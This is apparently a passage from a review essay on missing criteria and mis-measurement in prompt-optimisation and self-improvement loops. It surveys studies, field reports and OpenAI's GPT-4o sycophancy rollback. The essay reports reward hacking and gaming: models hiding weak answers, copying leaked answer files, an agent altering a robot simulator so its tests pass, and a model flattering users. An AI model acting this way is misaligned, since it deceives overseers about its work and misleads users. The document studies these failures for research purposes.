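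Other prompts produced hacking indirectly. One prohibited weak links and required the chain to be three words long. When the model couldn't meet both requirements, it usually used a weak link without disclosing the weakness. After cleaning, a few prompts still contained phrases that encouraged hacking, such as a description of the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script". Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would probably notice these oddities.

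Reading the prompts can also raise false alarms. In Hinted MMLU, the check flagged just over half of the prompts that led to little hacking. Most of these involved hints that were earlier answers by the model itself. The prompts told the model to repeat that answer, but the user's message told it not to, and the model didn't reliably obey the prompt. This is a minor problem for finding a missing criterion, since even an instruction that fails shows what the optimiser tried.

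### Criteria that optimisers bring with them

An optimiser can also add unstated criteria to a prompt from its own knowledge. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) told an optimiser to raise helpfulness and found that it also wrote safety into the prompt. This did not happen when the scores separated helpfulness from safety, so the safety criterion may have come from the score rather than from the optimiser's own knowledge.

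In Biddulph and Carroll's experiments, the models that rewrote the prompts "seemed reluctant to suggest reward hacking", probably because of their safety training, so the researchers added an explicit request for it. If the models were reluctant, they were applying a standard of their own rather than only pursuing the score. Reluctance may not fully explain the low hacking rates without the request, because some hacks were also hard to discover. In Word Chain, showing the optimiser high-scoring responses from a model trained by reinforcement learning raised the final proxy reward by 0.18, whereas the request alone raised it by 0.06, which was not statistically significant.

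Both observations concern standards that developers train into their models, such as safety and honesty, so they are poor evidence about qualities that matter only to particular users. Training may well make a model less likely to tell a frightened person that the streetlights are spying on them, but nothing comparable would make it less likely to drop a delivery date to shorten a summary. The protection is also fragile, since adding the one-paragraph request was enough to weaken it.

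The experiments also did not measure the whole process by which an imported criterion might survive. That would require counting the unstated criteria in each proposed rewrite, then checking how many remained in the final prompt and whether they matched what users wanted. Under GEPA's acceptance rule, many should disappear, especially those that lower the score.

### Stronger optimisers and stronger evaluators

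If the optimiser's own knowledge can fill some gaps, a more capable optimiser might help more than a more capable evaluator. Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement Through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, compared the two in a system for open-ended research tasks. In their loop, one model carries out the task, judges the result and revises the workflow, a text that defines several assistants, what each must report back, and the order in which a coordinator calls them. After each run, the evaluator compares the new output with the best one so far, and the optimiser uses the evaluator's comments to rewrite the workflow.

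The comparison used 12 programming tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. Qwen3.6-27B did the work in every version. In the basic version it was also the evaluator and the optimiser. In a second version GPT-5.5 replaced it as evaluator only, and in a third GPT-5.5 took over both roles. Three more versions kept GPT-5.5 as evaluator and gave the optimiser extra information about earlier attempts. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 served as outside judges, each voting three times. A workflow succeeded on a task if all six votes favoured its output over what the same model produced without a workflow.

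Replacing both roles produced successful workflows much sooner, and replacing only the evaluator helped less. Lee and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's ability can limit how quickly workflows improve. The basic version also succeeded on 11 of the 12 tasks within 20 rounds, so the difference was in speed.

No version combined a stronger optimiser with the original evaluator, so the results can't separate the benefit of a better optimiser from the benefit of pairing it with better comments. GPT-5.5 also cast half the outside votes, and those votes may have favoured workflows it had written.

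Chance also had a large effect on the votes. On one finance task, rounds 16 and 17 used the same workflow text and random seed. The first run won all six votes, but the second got stuck repeating the same command and lost all six. Across versions of the loop, the size of a revision barely correlated with the change in votes. With so much variation between runs, a loop that judges each workflow on a single run will sometimes keep a harmful change or reject a useful one.

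An optimiser can fail even when the score covers exactly what matters. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues started GEPA from a defective prompt on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, and accuracy fell from 23.8 to 13.5 per cent. No criterion was missing, so a better optimiser could have helped.

The comparison by Lee and colleagues gives no such guidance about omitted qualities. They varied how capable the evaluator was, but didn't set out to vary which qualities it considered. A stronger evaluator might notice more, but they didn't record whether it did. They also measured success by the judges' votes, so a quality that the judges overlooked could have disappeared from every workflow without affecting the results. A test for omission would need to withhold some known criteria from both the optimiser and the evaluator, then score the final outputs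 on them.

In one robotics task, the outside judges' votes did not reflect a flaw in the simulated test they were judging. A model that Lee and colleagues had trained on successful workflows was building the test to find out whether a robot could use tools. When the pushing and lever tasks failed, the model had the simulator changed so that objects moved directly towards the goal instead of responding to force. The robot then passed every task, but passing no longer showed that it could push anything. The judges still preferred this version by five votes to one.

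## Reports from systems in use

In three published accounts, people running optimisation loops in their own work found faults that nobody had planted. The accounts come from an engineer who optimised prompts for reviewing contracts and code, a roboticist whose agents rewrote a simulated robot's software for several weeks, and OpenAI, which withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days. Of these systems, only the robot had no users.

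### Prompt optimisation for contracts and code

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running prompt-optimisation loops on ten sets of test cases. Nine sets came from legal and commercial document review. In the tenth, a judge rated directories of software from 1 to 5 on qualities such as robustness.

An early version of the code-rating loop had a second model rewrite the judge's prompt, and kept the version whose ratings were closest to human ones. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without ratings, and the program that read its output silently entered a 3 for every quality. These 3s were closer to the human ratings than the judge's earlier mix of 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92 and the loop selected the placeholder prompt. Wahi writes that only a human audit caught this,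 although the paper also lists the incident among the rejections by its automatic checks.

This was mis-measurement, since the program recorded ratings that the judge had never given. But the error measure was also incomplete, because average error did not separately measure whether a judge could tell good code from bad. If experts rate three directories 2, 3 and 4, a judge that rates them 3, 4 and 5 gets the order right but has an average error of 1, while a judge that rates them all 3 has an average error of 0.67. Fixing the program would therefore not by itself have prevented the loop from choosing a judge that rates everything the same.

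In the compliance work, a model had to decide whether a contract clause broke a rule, quote the offending words and explain the problem. Each part had its own score. The judge that compared explanations with those of human reviewers gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms, and the optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a preamble full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the model's precision in finding defects stayed the same. This too was mis-measurement, because the score was meant to measure the quality of the reasoning. The mismatch is visible only because defect-finding had a separate score.

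The exact size of that jump is uncertain, because the two rates can't cover the same cases unless Wahi pooled several sets. The compliance sets have at most 19 cases each. In a set that small, 23.1 per cent can only be 3 out of 13, whereas 80.0 per cent requires a total of 5, 10 or 15 cases.

Wahi also tuned the code judge on 15 directories until 80 per cent of its ratings exactly matched the reference ratings. On all 54 directories, the same prompt matched only 51.9 per cent. If the judge matched 12 of the original 15 and 28 of the 54, it matched 16 of the other 39, or 41 per cent. The small sample gave too high an estimate of how well the judge agreed with the reference ratings in general, but no quality criterion was missing.

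Senior engineers had rated the 15 directories, but a language model tuned to agree with those engineers had rated the other 39, so some of the drop may reflect the model's mistakes. Wahi acknowledges that this treats a language model's ratings as ground truth, which the paper argues against.

Wahi tried to improve the judge in six rounds. Here are the results, with the percentages converted to numbers of directories:

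| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions, to counter leniency | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Limits on the score for code that leaks memory | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Limits on the score for code that leaves subscriptions open | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before the score instead of after it | 28 | 0.57 |

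Rounds 3 and 5 named defects that the judge had treated too leniently. For example, it gave a service that never released memory a 4 for robustness, while an expert gave it a 1. Naming these defects did not improve overall agreement, though a rule about one kind of defect can only help with directories that contain it. Wahi concludes that constraints on the form of the output work better than advice about what to value. The evidence is a gain of three directories over the starting point, measured in single runs, and repeating a run typically changed the result by one case.

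Faulty labels can also make an optimiser remove useful rules from a prompt. A program that imported human reviews marked a clause as compliant whenever a certain piece of text was absent from the record, even if the reviewer had commented that the clause was not compliant. When the model correctly reported that an agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses, the judge followed the label and marked the answer wrong. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which raised the score but made the model worse at reviewing agreements.

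Wahi discovered another fault by luck. In early runs, models with access to files found saved results containing the expected answers and copied them. They scored 100 per cent on 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1 per cent when Wahi removed the files and tools. One case was badly written, and its expected answer was that a full stop in a standard preamble broke the contract. No model would reach that answer by reviewing the contract honestly, so a perfect score meant that the model had seen it. Wahi now plants such "canary" cases deliberately.

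### What mechanical checks can catch

The system that Wahi built in response, called PROCTOR, separates the model that proposes a change from the component that applies it. If S is the current prompt and p the proposed change, the system keeps the change only if:

M(p) = 1, T(p) = 1 and R(S with p) ≥ R(S)

M is a set of mechanical checks that limit the number of edits and new examples, search for instructions to open files or run commands, and test that the prompt still produces output in the agreed format. T is the verdict of a reviewing model, the "Teacher", and R is the pass rate on the training cases. The Teacher can't overrule a mechanical rejection.

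In about fifty rounds of optimisation, the automatic checks stopped or reversed 13 changes. Six had passed the mechanical checks and been approved by the Teacher but then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent. Of the other seven, three contained instructions for the model to use tools, two added too many examples, one was the placeholder and one involved a canary.

Each mechanical check looks for a fault that someone has already described. For example, the format check would stop another prompt that produced no ratings. As Wahi puts it, "Deterministic checks are only as good as their enumeration." Canaries are more general because they reveal leaked answers however the leak happened, but they don't reveal a quality missing from the criteria, since that involves no leak. The held-out cases don't reveal it either, because the system scores them on the same criteria as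 the training cases.

The line "leave out anything about future events" in the support-call example would pass both M and R, because it is a single edit, requires no tools, preserves the format and raises the score. The Teacher might object, but it is instructed to assess whether a change generalises, fits the prompt's structure, is concise and can be carried out. None of these criteria concerns what the follow-up team needs.

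Unlike GEPA, PROCTOR keeps changes that leave the score unchanged. A line telling the model to record promises could therefore survive if the summaries stayed short enough, but a later change that deleted the line could also be kept.

Wahi also lists three faults that have no mechanical remedy. One arose when a model found an illegal 36-month term in a contract and the judge failed it for not reporting a stray semicolon. A human expert who reviewed the verdict recognised that the illegal term mattered more than the semicolon.

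### A robot that learned its evaluators' errors

*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes a project in which the evaluators had even more influence. Coding agents watched a simulated household robot fail, wrote new skills or installed outside models, and tested each change before the robot used it. The main task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. People could repair the evaluators, tests and memory, but not write skills for the robot.

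Over 123 rounds, 57 changes passed the tests, yet the robot failed all 486 completed attempts at the fridge task. It also failed all 256 attempts at placing items in a cabinet, and succeeded in 14 of 230 attempts at placing them in a sink. In nine of those 14, an intermediate step had failed. Typically, the gripper opened in the wrong place and the object happened to fall into the sink. The task's success test checked where the object ended up, but not whether the robot had placed it there reliably.

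Most of the other faults were measurement errors. One evaluator treated an object as reachable if it was within 0.85 metres of the arm's base. The agents learned to park the robot at that limit, and in 276 of the recorded successes the object was between 0.849 and 0.850 metres from the base. From there, the arm couldn't reach the object to grasp it.

More informative evaluators led to better changes. At first the agents kept adjusting how the robot chose among visible objects, although the condiments were out of sight. Once the evaluator was repaired, its output showed that no camera could see the target. The agents then requested a model for choosing new viewpoints, found a bug in it and built a search skill. Wang writes that out-of-view failures then disappeared, but the round-by-round record shows that some returned later.

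The acceptance tests also shaped what the robot learned. To pass the first test, a change had to fix at least 60 per cent of the recorded examples of a failure. Most failures had only one or two recorded examples, so a change that fixed one of two was rejected. The rejected changes included 119 that had fixed at least one example. Other tests were too lenient. Between rounds 40 and 65, the system accepted 22 changes that had neither won nor lost any comparison on new scenes. The comparisons were also unreliable. Wang repeated 36 comparisons in which the old and new skills had produced different results, and 16 of the differences did not recur.

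Even a real improvement could have almost no effect on the task, which took about fifteen steps. Wang expresses this as:

gain in task success = chance of reaching the step × gain at that step × chance of completing the rest

From round 66 on, only 2.7 per cent of fridge attempts got through the first four steps. Making the fifth step 20 percentage points more reliable would therefore have raised overall success by at most 0.54 points, even if every later step had always worked. Early steps also produced most of the failures the agents could learn from. Of the 57 accepted changes, 51 concerned perception, the first step of every task.

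### When the observations stop changing

From round 90 to round 102, the fridge and cabinet attempts had the same outcomes in every round. The loop used the same four starting scenes for each task, kept its best earlier programs and ran them in a largely deterministic simulator. It therefore kept reporting the same failures, and the agents worked on some of them more than twenty times.

Observing an outcome that a loop can already predict with certainty provides no information. The agents could still learn from testing different changes, but those tests rarely led to an accepted change, and the next round began with the same failures. A more capable agent might have used the old evidence to find a better change, but repeating the attempts could not supply new evidence.

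Faulty records made this worse. The agents could ask for research into a missing capability, but the system misclassified 88 proposals containing such requests as code, tested them, and recorded them as failed attempts, although nobody had tried the ideas. Agents then read the history and declined to ask again.

Wang recommends keeping a fixed set of scenes to detect deterioration and using part of every round for new ones, but the experiment did not test this. New scenes would expose the agents to new failures, but the evaluators would still apply the same rules. Testing in a different kitchen wouldn't correct the 0.85-metre rule unless someone compared it with the arm's actual reach.

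The agents noticed some of these problems. They complained 34 times about missing information on the robot's actuators, and the description they had been given did leave out a torso lift that would have let the robot reach the top shelf. When agents declined to change a skill and explained why, they often identified a real fault in the evaluation system. But only people could repair that system, and they had to decide what it should measure. They made 113 repairs, about two for every change that the tests accepted.

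### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning that its responses were aimed too much at pleasing users. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's checks did not stop the release.

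OpenAI trains its models with several weighted reward signals. For this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, and A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new version and compare their reactions with other users'. The offline results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B tests seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy.

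OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It completed the release on Friday 25 April and monitored usage and feedback over the next two days. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The release tests did not cover sycophancy, and the new thumbs-up signal did not accurately measure how well an answer served the user. The main signal had also restrained sycophancy until other signals weakened its influence. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* calls the result reward hacking. OpenAI says only that the changes "may have played a part", and its account includes no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up signal.

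OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to be sycophantic. The company also had research under way on related problems, such as emotional reliance. But it had no test for sycophancy that a new version had to pass.

The case also shows why it is hard to score outputs by how much users value them, as the irrelevance theorem suggests. Someone who asks whether to quit a job can rate the answer at once, but may not find out for months whether the advice was good. OpenAI promised in its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

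### How OpenAI has measured sycophancy since

After the rollback, OpenAI made sycophancy an explicit criterion. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in August, describes scoring responses for sycophancy and using the score as a reward in training. It also reports offline tests and a measurement on real conversations. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) added tests for two related problems: encouraging unhealthy emotional dependence, and responding badly to users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The main results were:

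| Measure | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, offline (lower is better) | GPT-4o: 0.145 | GPT-5 main model: 0.052; GPT-5 thinking model: 0.040 |
| Sycophancy in real conversations | GPT-4o: baseline | GPT-5 main model: down 69% for free users, 75% for paid users |
| Emotional reliance, acceptable responses | August GPT-5: 0.507 | October GPT-5: 0.976 |
| Mental health, acceptable responses | August GPT-5: 0.273 | October GPT-5: 0.926 |

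Training on a sycophancy score should improve that score even if the scorer misses some kinds of flattery. The figures from real conversations are therefore stronger evidence, although they too depend on how OpenAI defined sycophancy. They are also preliminary and show only the relative decline, not the underlying rate.

Adding a criterion can expose a weakness in a system already in use, as the August model's results on the October tests illustrate. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that emotional dependency was hard to measure, and it ran the new tests on that model only later. The model scored 0.273, but OpenAI had built the tests around cases that its models handled poorly, so the score does not mean that most ordinary responses were unacceptable.

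OpenAI still faced pressure to please users after the rollback. Users found GPT-5 too formal, so soon after its release OpenAI made it warmer, with additions such as "Good question". According to BGR's *AI Personality Changes*, the company said that internal tests found no increase in sycophancy. Unlike with the update it had rolled back, OpenAI had a measure of sycophancy to consult before making this change.

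Before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI extended its tests beyond single responses by adding simulated conversations, in which a model plays a difficult user and reacts to each answer. These can reveal problems that develop only over a long exchange. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports results from such conversations on emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm. The new model performed about as well as its predecessor, with a decline on emotional reliance that was not statistically significant. In online trials, OpenAI also saw no increase in undesirable responses in these areas.

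These tests overlap with sycophancy but don't cover all of it. A model could praise a hopeless business plan without encouraging emotional dependence or mishandling a mental-health crisis. OpenAI released a revised version of GPT-5.5 Instant four weeks after the original. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes an announcement in which a research lead said the new version was better on sycophancy, without giving a figure. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes simulated mental-health conversations and tests for deceiving users, but its sections on model safety, health and alignment have no heading for sycophancy. The card may discuss it under another heading. The figures from 2025 and the later tests measure different things, so they can't be combined into a trend.

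### Failures that go unreported

These accounts often explain how someone found a failure, but not how common such failures are. Wahi recorded faults while working on other goals and warns readers not to infer frequencies from the list. The 13 interventions in about fifty rounds don't give a failure rate either, since they cover only problems the checks could detect.

We also can't tell from these accounts what would have happened otherwise. Wang had a single run with no comparison group, and changed the agents' models, the tasks and the tests along the way. A different agent might have got the mustard onto the shelf, or learned the evaluators' errors faster. OpenAI's A/B tests had a comparison group but didn't measure sycophancy. A longer trial might have exposed the problem or produced more favourable ratings.

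Most of the faults in these reports are mis-measurements, but that may be because mis-measurement is easier to detect. A second measure can contradict the first, as the precision of defect-finding contradicted the score for explanations. When no measure covers a quality, nothing in the data conflicts with a rising score. OpenAI learned of its missing criterion within days because so many people were using the model.

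## Studies of how people state their criteria

OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update, but none of its release tests checked for it. People often know that something matters and still leave it out when they write down what to check. Decision researchers have measured how much people leave out, in studies unrelated to AI.

### People recognise more than they list

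*Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) reports three studies in which business students stated their objectives for a decision that mattered to them. An objective is anything a person wants from the decision, so it plays the same role as a criterion.

1. The students wrote down every objective that was relevant to them.
2. They read a master list of about 30 possible objectives and ticked the relevant ones.
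3. They matched the objectives they had written to the ones they had ticked. A ticked objective with no match was one they had left out.
4. They ranked or rated the importance of the ticked objectives.

These are the average results per student:

| Decision | Students | Ticked and already listed | Ticked but left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business school, already chosen | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Weekend executive programme, already chosen | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
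| Summer internship, not yet chosen | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The paper's abstract says that people omitted "nearly half" of their objectives, but in all three studies they omitted slightly more than half on average. Lack of time doesn't explain the omissions, because the students choosing internships had a week to think, received a reminder partway through, and were free to consult other people.

Participants left out objectives they considered important. In the first study, 10 per cent of students did not list the objective they later ranked first, and 71 per cent missed at least one of their top five. In the second study, the figures were 35 and 79 per cent. In the third, students rated importance from 1 to 9, giving an average of 7.4 to the objectives they had listed and 6.8 to those they had left out.

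The paper also describes Keeney's interviews with 12 executives of Seagate Software, a newly assembled company, about what it should achieve. He prompted them with questions about customers, shareholders and other groups, then sent each executive a written list to correct. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, of which the average executive named 14, or 36 per cent. Only three mentioned good service, and only one mentioned recognising employees' achievements. The executives agreed as a group that the combined list represented what the company wanted, but they didn't each tick the objectives they endorsed, so the 36 per cent isn't directly comparable with the students' results.

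The students were also choosing for themselves. A team that writes criteria for a support summariser has to think of what other people need, which is probably harder.

### Whether the master list makes items seem relevant

A student may tick "lets me work with a diverse group of people" because it sounds sensible, without having cared about it before. If so, some of the apparent omissions result from showing students the master list.

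Bond and colleagues reply that the students were anonymous, so they had little reason to tick items just to look thorough, and that they would have been unlikely to rate items ticked for that reason as important. In the second study, students ranked their top ten objectives about a week after making their lists, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. The objectives they had left off their lists had an average rank of 5.8, close to the 5.1 for those they had listed.

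The third study added two comparison items to the importance ratings, which students gave about five days after ticking the list. Mentoring other employees, which no student had mentioned and wasn't on the master list, received an average rating of 2.9. Improving communication skills, which only five students had ticked, received 4.7. Both are well below the 6.8 for omitted objectives.

These checks show that students didn't rate everything highly and that they still valued the ticked objectives days later. The checks don't fully answer the objection, because no student could tick the mentoring item. A more direct test would put some irrelevant items on the master list and count how often students tick them.

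The matching step also introduced errors in both directions. Some students matched generously, including one who counted "has a multicultural and multidisciplinary group of coworkers" as a match for meeting senior managers, which made the original list look more complete than it was. Students in the first study had also written down an average of 1.8 objectives that matched nothing on the master list. Including those raises the share they had listed from 44 per cent to about half.

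Bond and colleagues didn't test whether people with longer lists make better decisions. A list affects an optimiser's output more directly than it affects a person's decision, because a quality that nobody lists adds nothing to the optimiser's score.

### Narrow and shallow thinking

In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) asked students to list their objectives for buying a poster, then showed them 36 possible objectives and asked why they had missed any. Of the 78 students who gave usable answers, 49 per cent said they had thought too narrowly, for example by concentrating on a few aspects of the poster, and 36 per cent said they had thought too shallowly, giving the question too little attention. Only 6 per cent said they couldn't put their objectives into words.

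People's explanations of their own lapses are weak evidence, and the students had read in the question that such lapses were common. The 2008 paper had also argued against lack of effort as the cause, because students who listed few objectives didn't later recognise more objectives than the others.

Bond and colleagues also looked for narrow thinking in the earlier data, by sorting each master list into four categories. In the first set of data, students listed an average of 2.60 objectives in their best category, compared with the 1.84 expected if categories made no difference. In their worst category they listed 0.58, compared with an expected 1.36. But this method would show a gap even if people listed objectives at random, because it picks each person's best and worst categories after the fact.

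Narrow thinking is still a plausible explanation for many omissions. A support team that starts by thinking about how easy a summary is to read might list brevity, format and plain wording, and never consider what the reader has to do next.

### Prompts that lengthen the list

The same paper reports tests of several ways to help people list more of their objectives. In the largest experiment, 295 students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for choosing an internship. Each then received one of six requests to extend the list. Five of the requests began with a warning that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives at first, and that the missing ones are just as important.

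| Request | Objectives added | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any more under four category names | 3.56 | 81% |

Four in five students added nothing after the plain request, which resembles someone asking at the end of a team meeting whether the list is complete. The warning greatly increased the number of objectives they added, and a high target increased it further, although students asked for nine more produced about five. Adding category names to the warning yielded less than one extra objective, a difference that may be due to chance. Students rated the added objectives about as highly as their original ones (7.23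 and 7.28, respectively), so they don't seem to have been padding their lists.

However, a longer list isn't always more complete. In another experiment, 158 students listed their objectives for choosing a business school. Those given category names from the start listed an average of 12.7 objectives, while those without help listed 9.2. But both groups then found an average of 7.9 more on the master list. The categories seem to have led students to write more specific objectives without covering more of what mattered to them.

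A third group in that experiment saw four sample objectives, three of which concerned reputation or ranking. After adjustment for the samples, these students did not list significantly more objectives than the unaided group, and they left out 10.8 on average. Memory researchers have found a similar effect, in which seeing part of a list makes the rest harder to recall.

Category headings seem to help more on a second attempt. Twenty doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 objectives for a dissertation topic, then saw five category headings and added 4.5 more. The additions covered 2.9 new items on the master list, an improvement of about 30 per cent. The study had no comparison group, so the second attempt itself may have produced much of this gain. The students still missed about 9 of the 22 objectives they later ticked.

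Bond and colleagues recommend that each person first make a list alone, then try to double its length, and only then discuss it with others or consult a ready-made list. At the support company, the follow-up staff, the billing staff and a supervisor could each do this. As at Seagate, the combined list would probably contain criteria that most of them had missed.

### Criteria that change during grading

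All these aids help people retrieve objectives they already have or can work out by thinking. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed people forming criteria in response to a model's outputs. Nine practitioners who had built systems with language models used a tool called EvalGen. It suggests criteria for a prompt, asks the user to grade outputs as good or bad, and selects the automatic checks that agree best with those grades. The study's prompt told a model to extract up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets.

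Five of the nine practitioners wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for instance, at first failed any output in which an extracted entity was not a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another practitioner began to wonder whether "Nike" was an acceptable answer when the tweet contained only the hashtag "#Nike". "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this person said.

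Shankar and colleagues call these changes *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they also need to grade outputs to work out their criteria. The drift also makes early grades unreliable. One practitioner twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with previous grades, so a program that learned from those grades would have learned a standard the person no longer held.

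The two forms of drift affect an optimiser differently. Adding a criterion can repair an omission, but when people reinterpret a criterion, a judge applying the old wording will mismeasure the quality they now mean.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't completely determine their criteria before they judge outputs. A study of nine people, who worked for up to 40 minutes and mostly on one task, can't establish anything so general, but it does show that a first list of criteria may need revision. They also doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because the changes depended on which outputs people saw, though the sessions were too short to test this. They compare the process to courts, where new cases keep raising questions that the existing rules don't answer.

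Eight of the nine participants were pleased that EvalGen's suggested criteria reflected what they wanted, and one said that the suggestions helped with writer's block. The ninth received some that made no sense for judging a single output, such as response time. But their approval is weak evidence that the criteria were complete, because someone who has forgotten about promises is unlikely to notice that the suggestions leave them out too. INFORMS's *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* describes a more demanding test, which compares machine-written lists with experts' lists.

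### Discovery or overfitting

The practitioners who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realised that it was too strict, or they may have grown used to the model's output and lowered their standards. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) raise this question in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, after a study of five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used such services. The participants wrote criteria for three tasks in nutrition or mathematics teaching, first from the prompt alone and then after reading three outputs for each task.

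Some of the later criteria corrected faults in the outputs. A dietitian added a criterion to exclude the paleo diet and carb cycling after an output recommended diets that the dietitian considered potentially harmful. Other criteria described something an output had already done. After an output began by saying that a breakfast cereal was a poor choice for the user, a dietitian added that an answer should say "right away" whether a product is ideal.

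Reading the outputs also seems to have shifted the dietitians' attention. They wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand before reading any outputs, and an average of 4.2 each afterwards. Criteria about asking the user follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6. The second count includes only new and revised criteria, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the dietitians had abandoned their earlier ones.

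Criteria revised after seeing outputs may fit those particular outputs too closely. Szymanski and colleagues compare this to overfitting in machine learning, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. They didn't test whether the later criteria produced better evaluations, so their study can't show how much of the change in criteria was overfitting. They recommend asking experts for criteria before showing them any outputs, then having them review outputs for errors and gaps if resources allow. This records what the experts wanted before the outputs could influence them.

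How a criterion arose doesn't settle whether to keep it. The dietitian may really prefer answers that begin with a verdict but never have thought about it, much as the business students recognised objectives they hadn't listed. A better test is whether the criterion still matters when the outputs change. Suppose a supervisor adds a criterion for promises after reading a summary that omits the Friday delivery promise. The next employee needs to know what was promised, whichever model writes the summary. If the supervisor instead requires bold headings because the first ten summaries had them, that preference may disappear when another model writes clear summaries without headings.

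A new criterion may be a real discovery, or it may be overfitted to the outputs people reviewed. Teams could test this by reconsidering the criterion a week later, applying it to another model's outputs, or checking whether employees work less well with summaries that don't meet it. Szymanski and colleagues and Shankar and colleagues ran none of these tests, so we don't know how many of the new criteria in their studies were discoveries and how many were overfitted.

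*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) uses a method that can separate a change in people's standards from a change in the outputs. The same people rated a set of control ideas twice, and the researchers subtracted each person's change on those ideas from that person's later ratings of AI-generated ideas. Similarly, if a supervisor marks twenty old summaries half a point lower in March than in January, stricter standards probably account for half a point of any fall in the marks for new summaries. The method can't establish whether the earlier or the later standard is better.

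### Attune and criteria drawn from examples

Attune, a more recent tool, drafts the criteria itself. Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (*Who's Keeping Score?*, 2026) designed it after watching 12 practitioners try to improve a model's scores by chatting with it. Like EvalGen's users, these practitioners found their criteria gradually, and one wondered whether the list would ever be exhaustive.

Attune uses a language model to compare pairs of records, such as student essays, and give reasons for each preference. It condenses the reasons into criteria, then assigns scores that contradict as few comparisons as possible, giving extra weight to ties. Users can edit the criteria, move a record to a different score, or describe a change in words.

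Eight experts in medicine, law, education and AI evaluation each used Attune for 35 to 40 minutes. Five added one or two criteria, and five deleted one to three; two did both. For example, an emergency surgeon added the patient's age because blood loss is more dangerous for children. After first inspecting the list of criteria, the experts rarely returned to it. They spent most of the remaining time on the scores and on how the criteria combined. One asked Attune to give less weight to the number of examples in an essay and more to persuasive reasoning.

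The experts saw Attune's criteria before writing any of their own, so the study can't show what they would have listed unaided. This makes it weaker evidence that criteria settle quickly once people have a good draft. The business students who saw sample objectives first did worse than those who saw none. Attune's list could have had a similar effect, although it was much fuller than the students' four samples.

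Most of the experts considered the list exhaustive. Some tested it by adding a criterion, and felt reassured when Attune found no record that met it. Their reassurance makes sense for ranking records, because a criterion that every record fails can't change their order, but it would be a mistake when improving a system. If the support team added "records what the customer was promised" and every summary failed, they would have found a serious omission.

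Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that Attune can find only qualities that appear in the records, and that its list may be incomplete. If none of the summaries mentions promises, the model can't compare how they handle them, and someone has to go back to the calls.

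## Tests of criteria found by machines

Like Attune, other programs that derive criteria depend on the material they receive, so they can't tell the follow-up team from the billing team if both supply the same material. Chen and colleagues, in their survey of rubrics, group criteria by whether they rest on the task, the model's behaviour or outside knowledge. For finding omissions, it matters more where a method gets information that the existing score lacks. In the support-call example, the sources compare as follows:

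| Source of new information | When it could lead to a criterion for promises | Could it tell the follow-up team from the billing team? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own knowledge | The model associates support calls with promises | No |
| Comparisons between outputs | Some summaries record promises and others don't | No |
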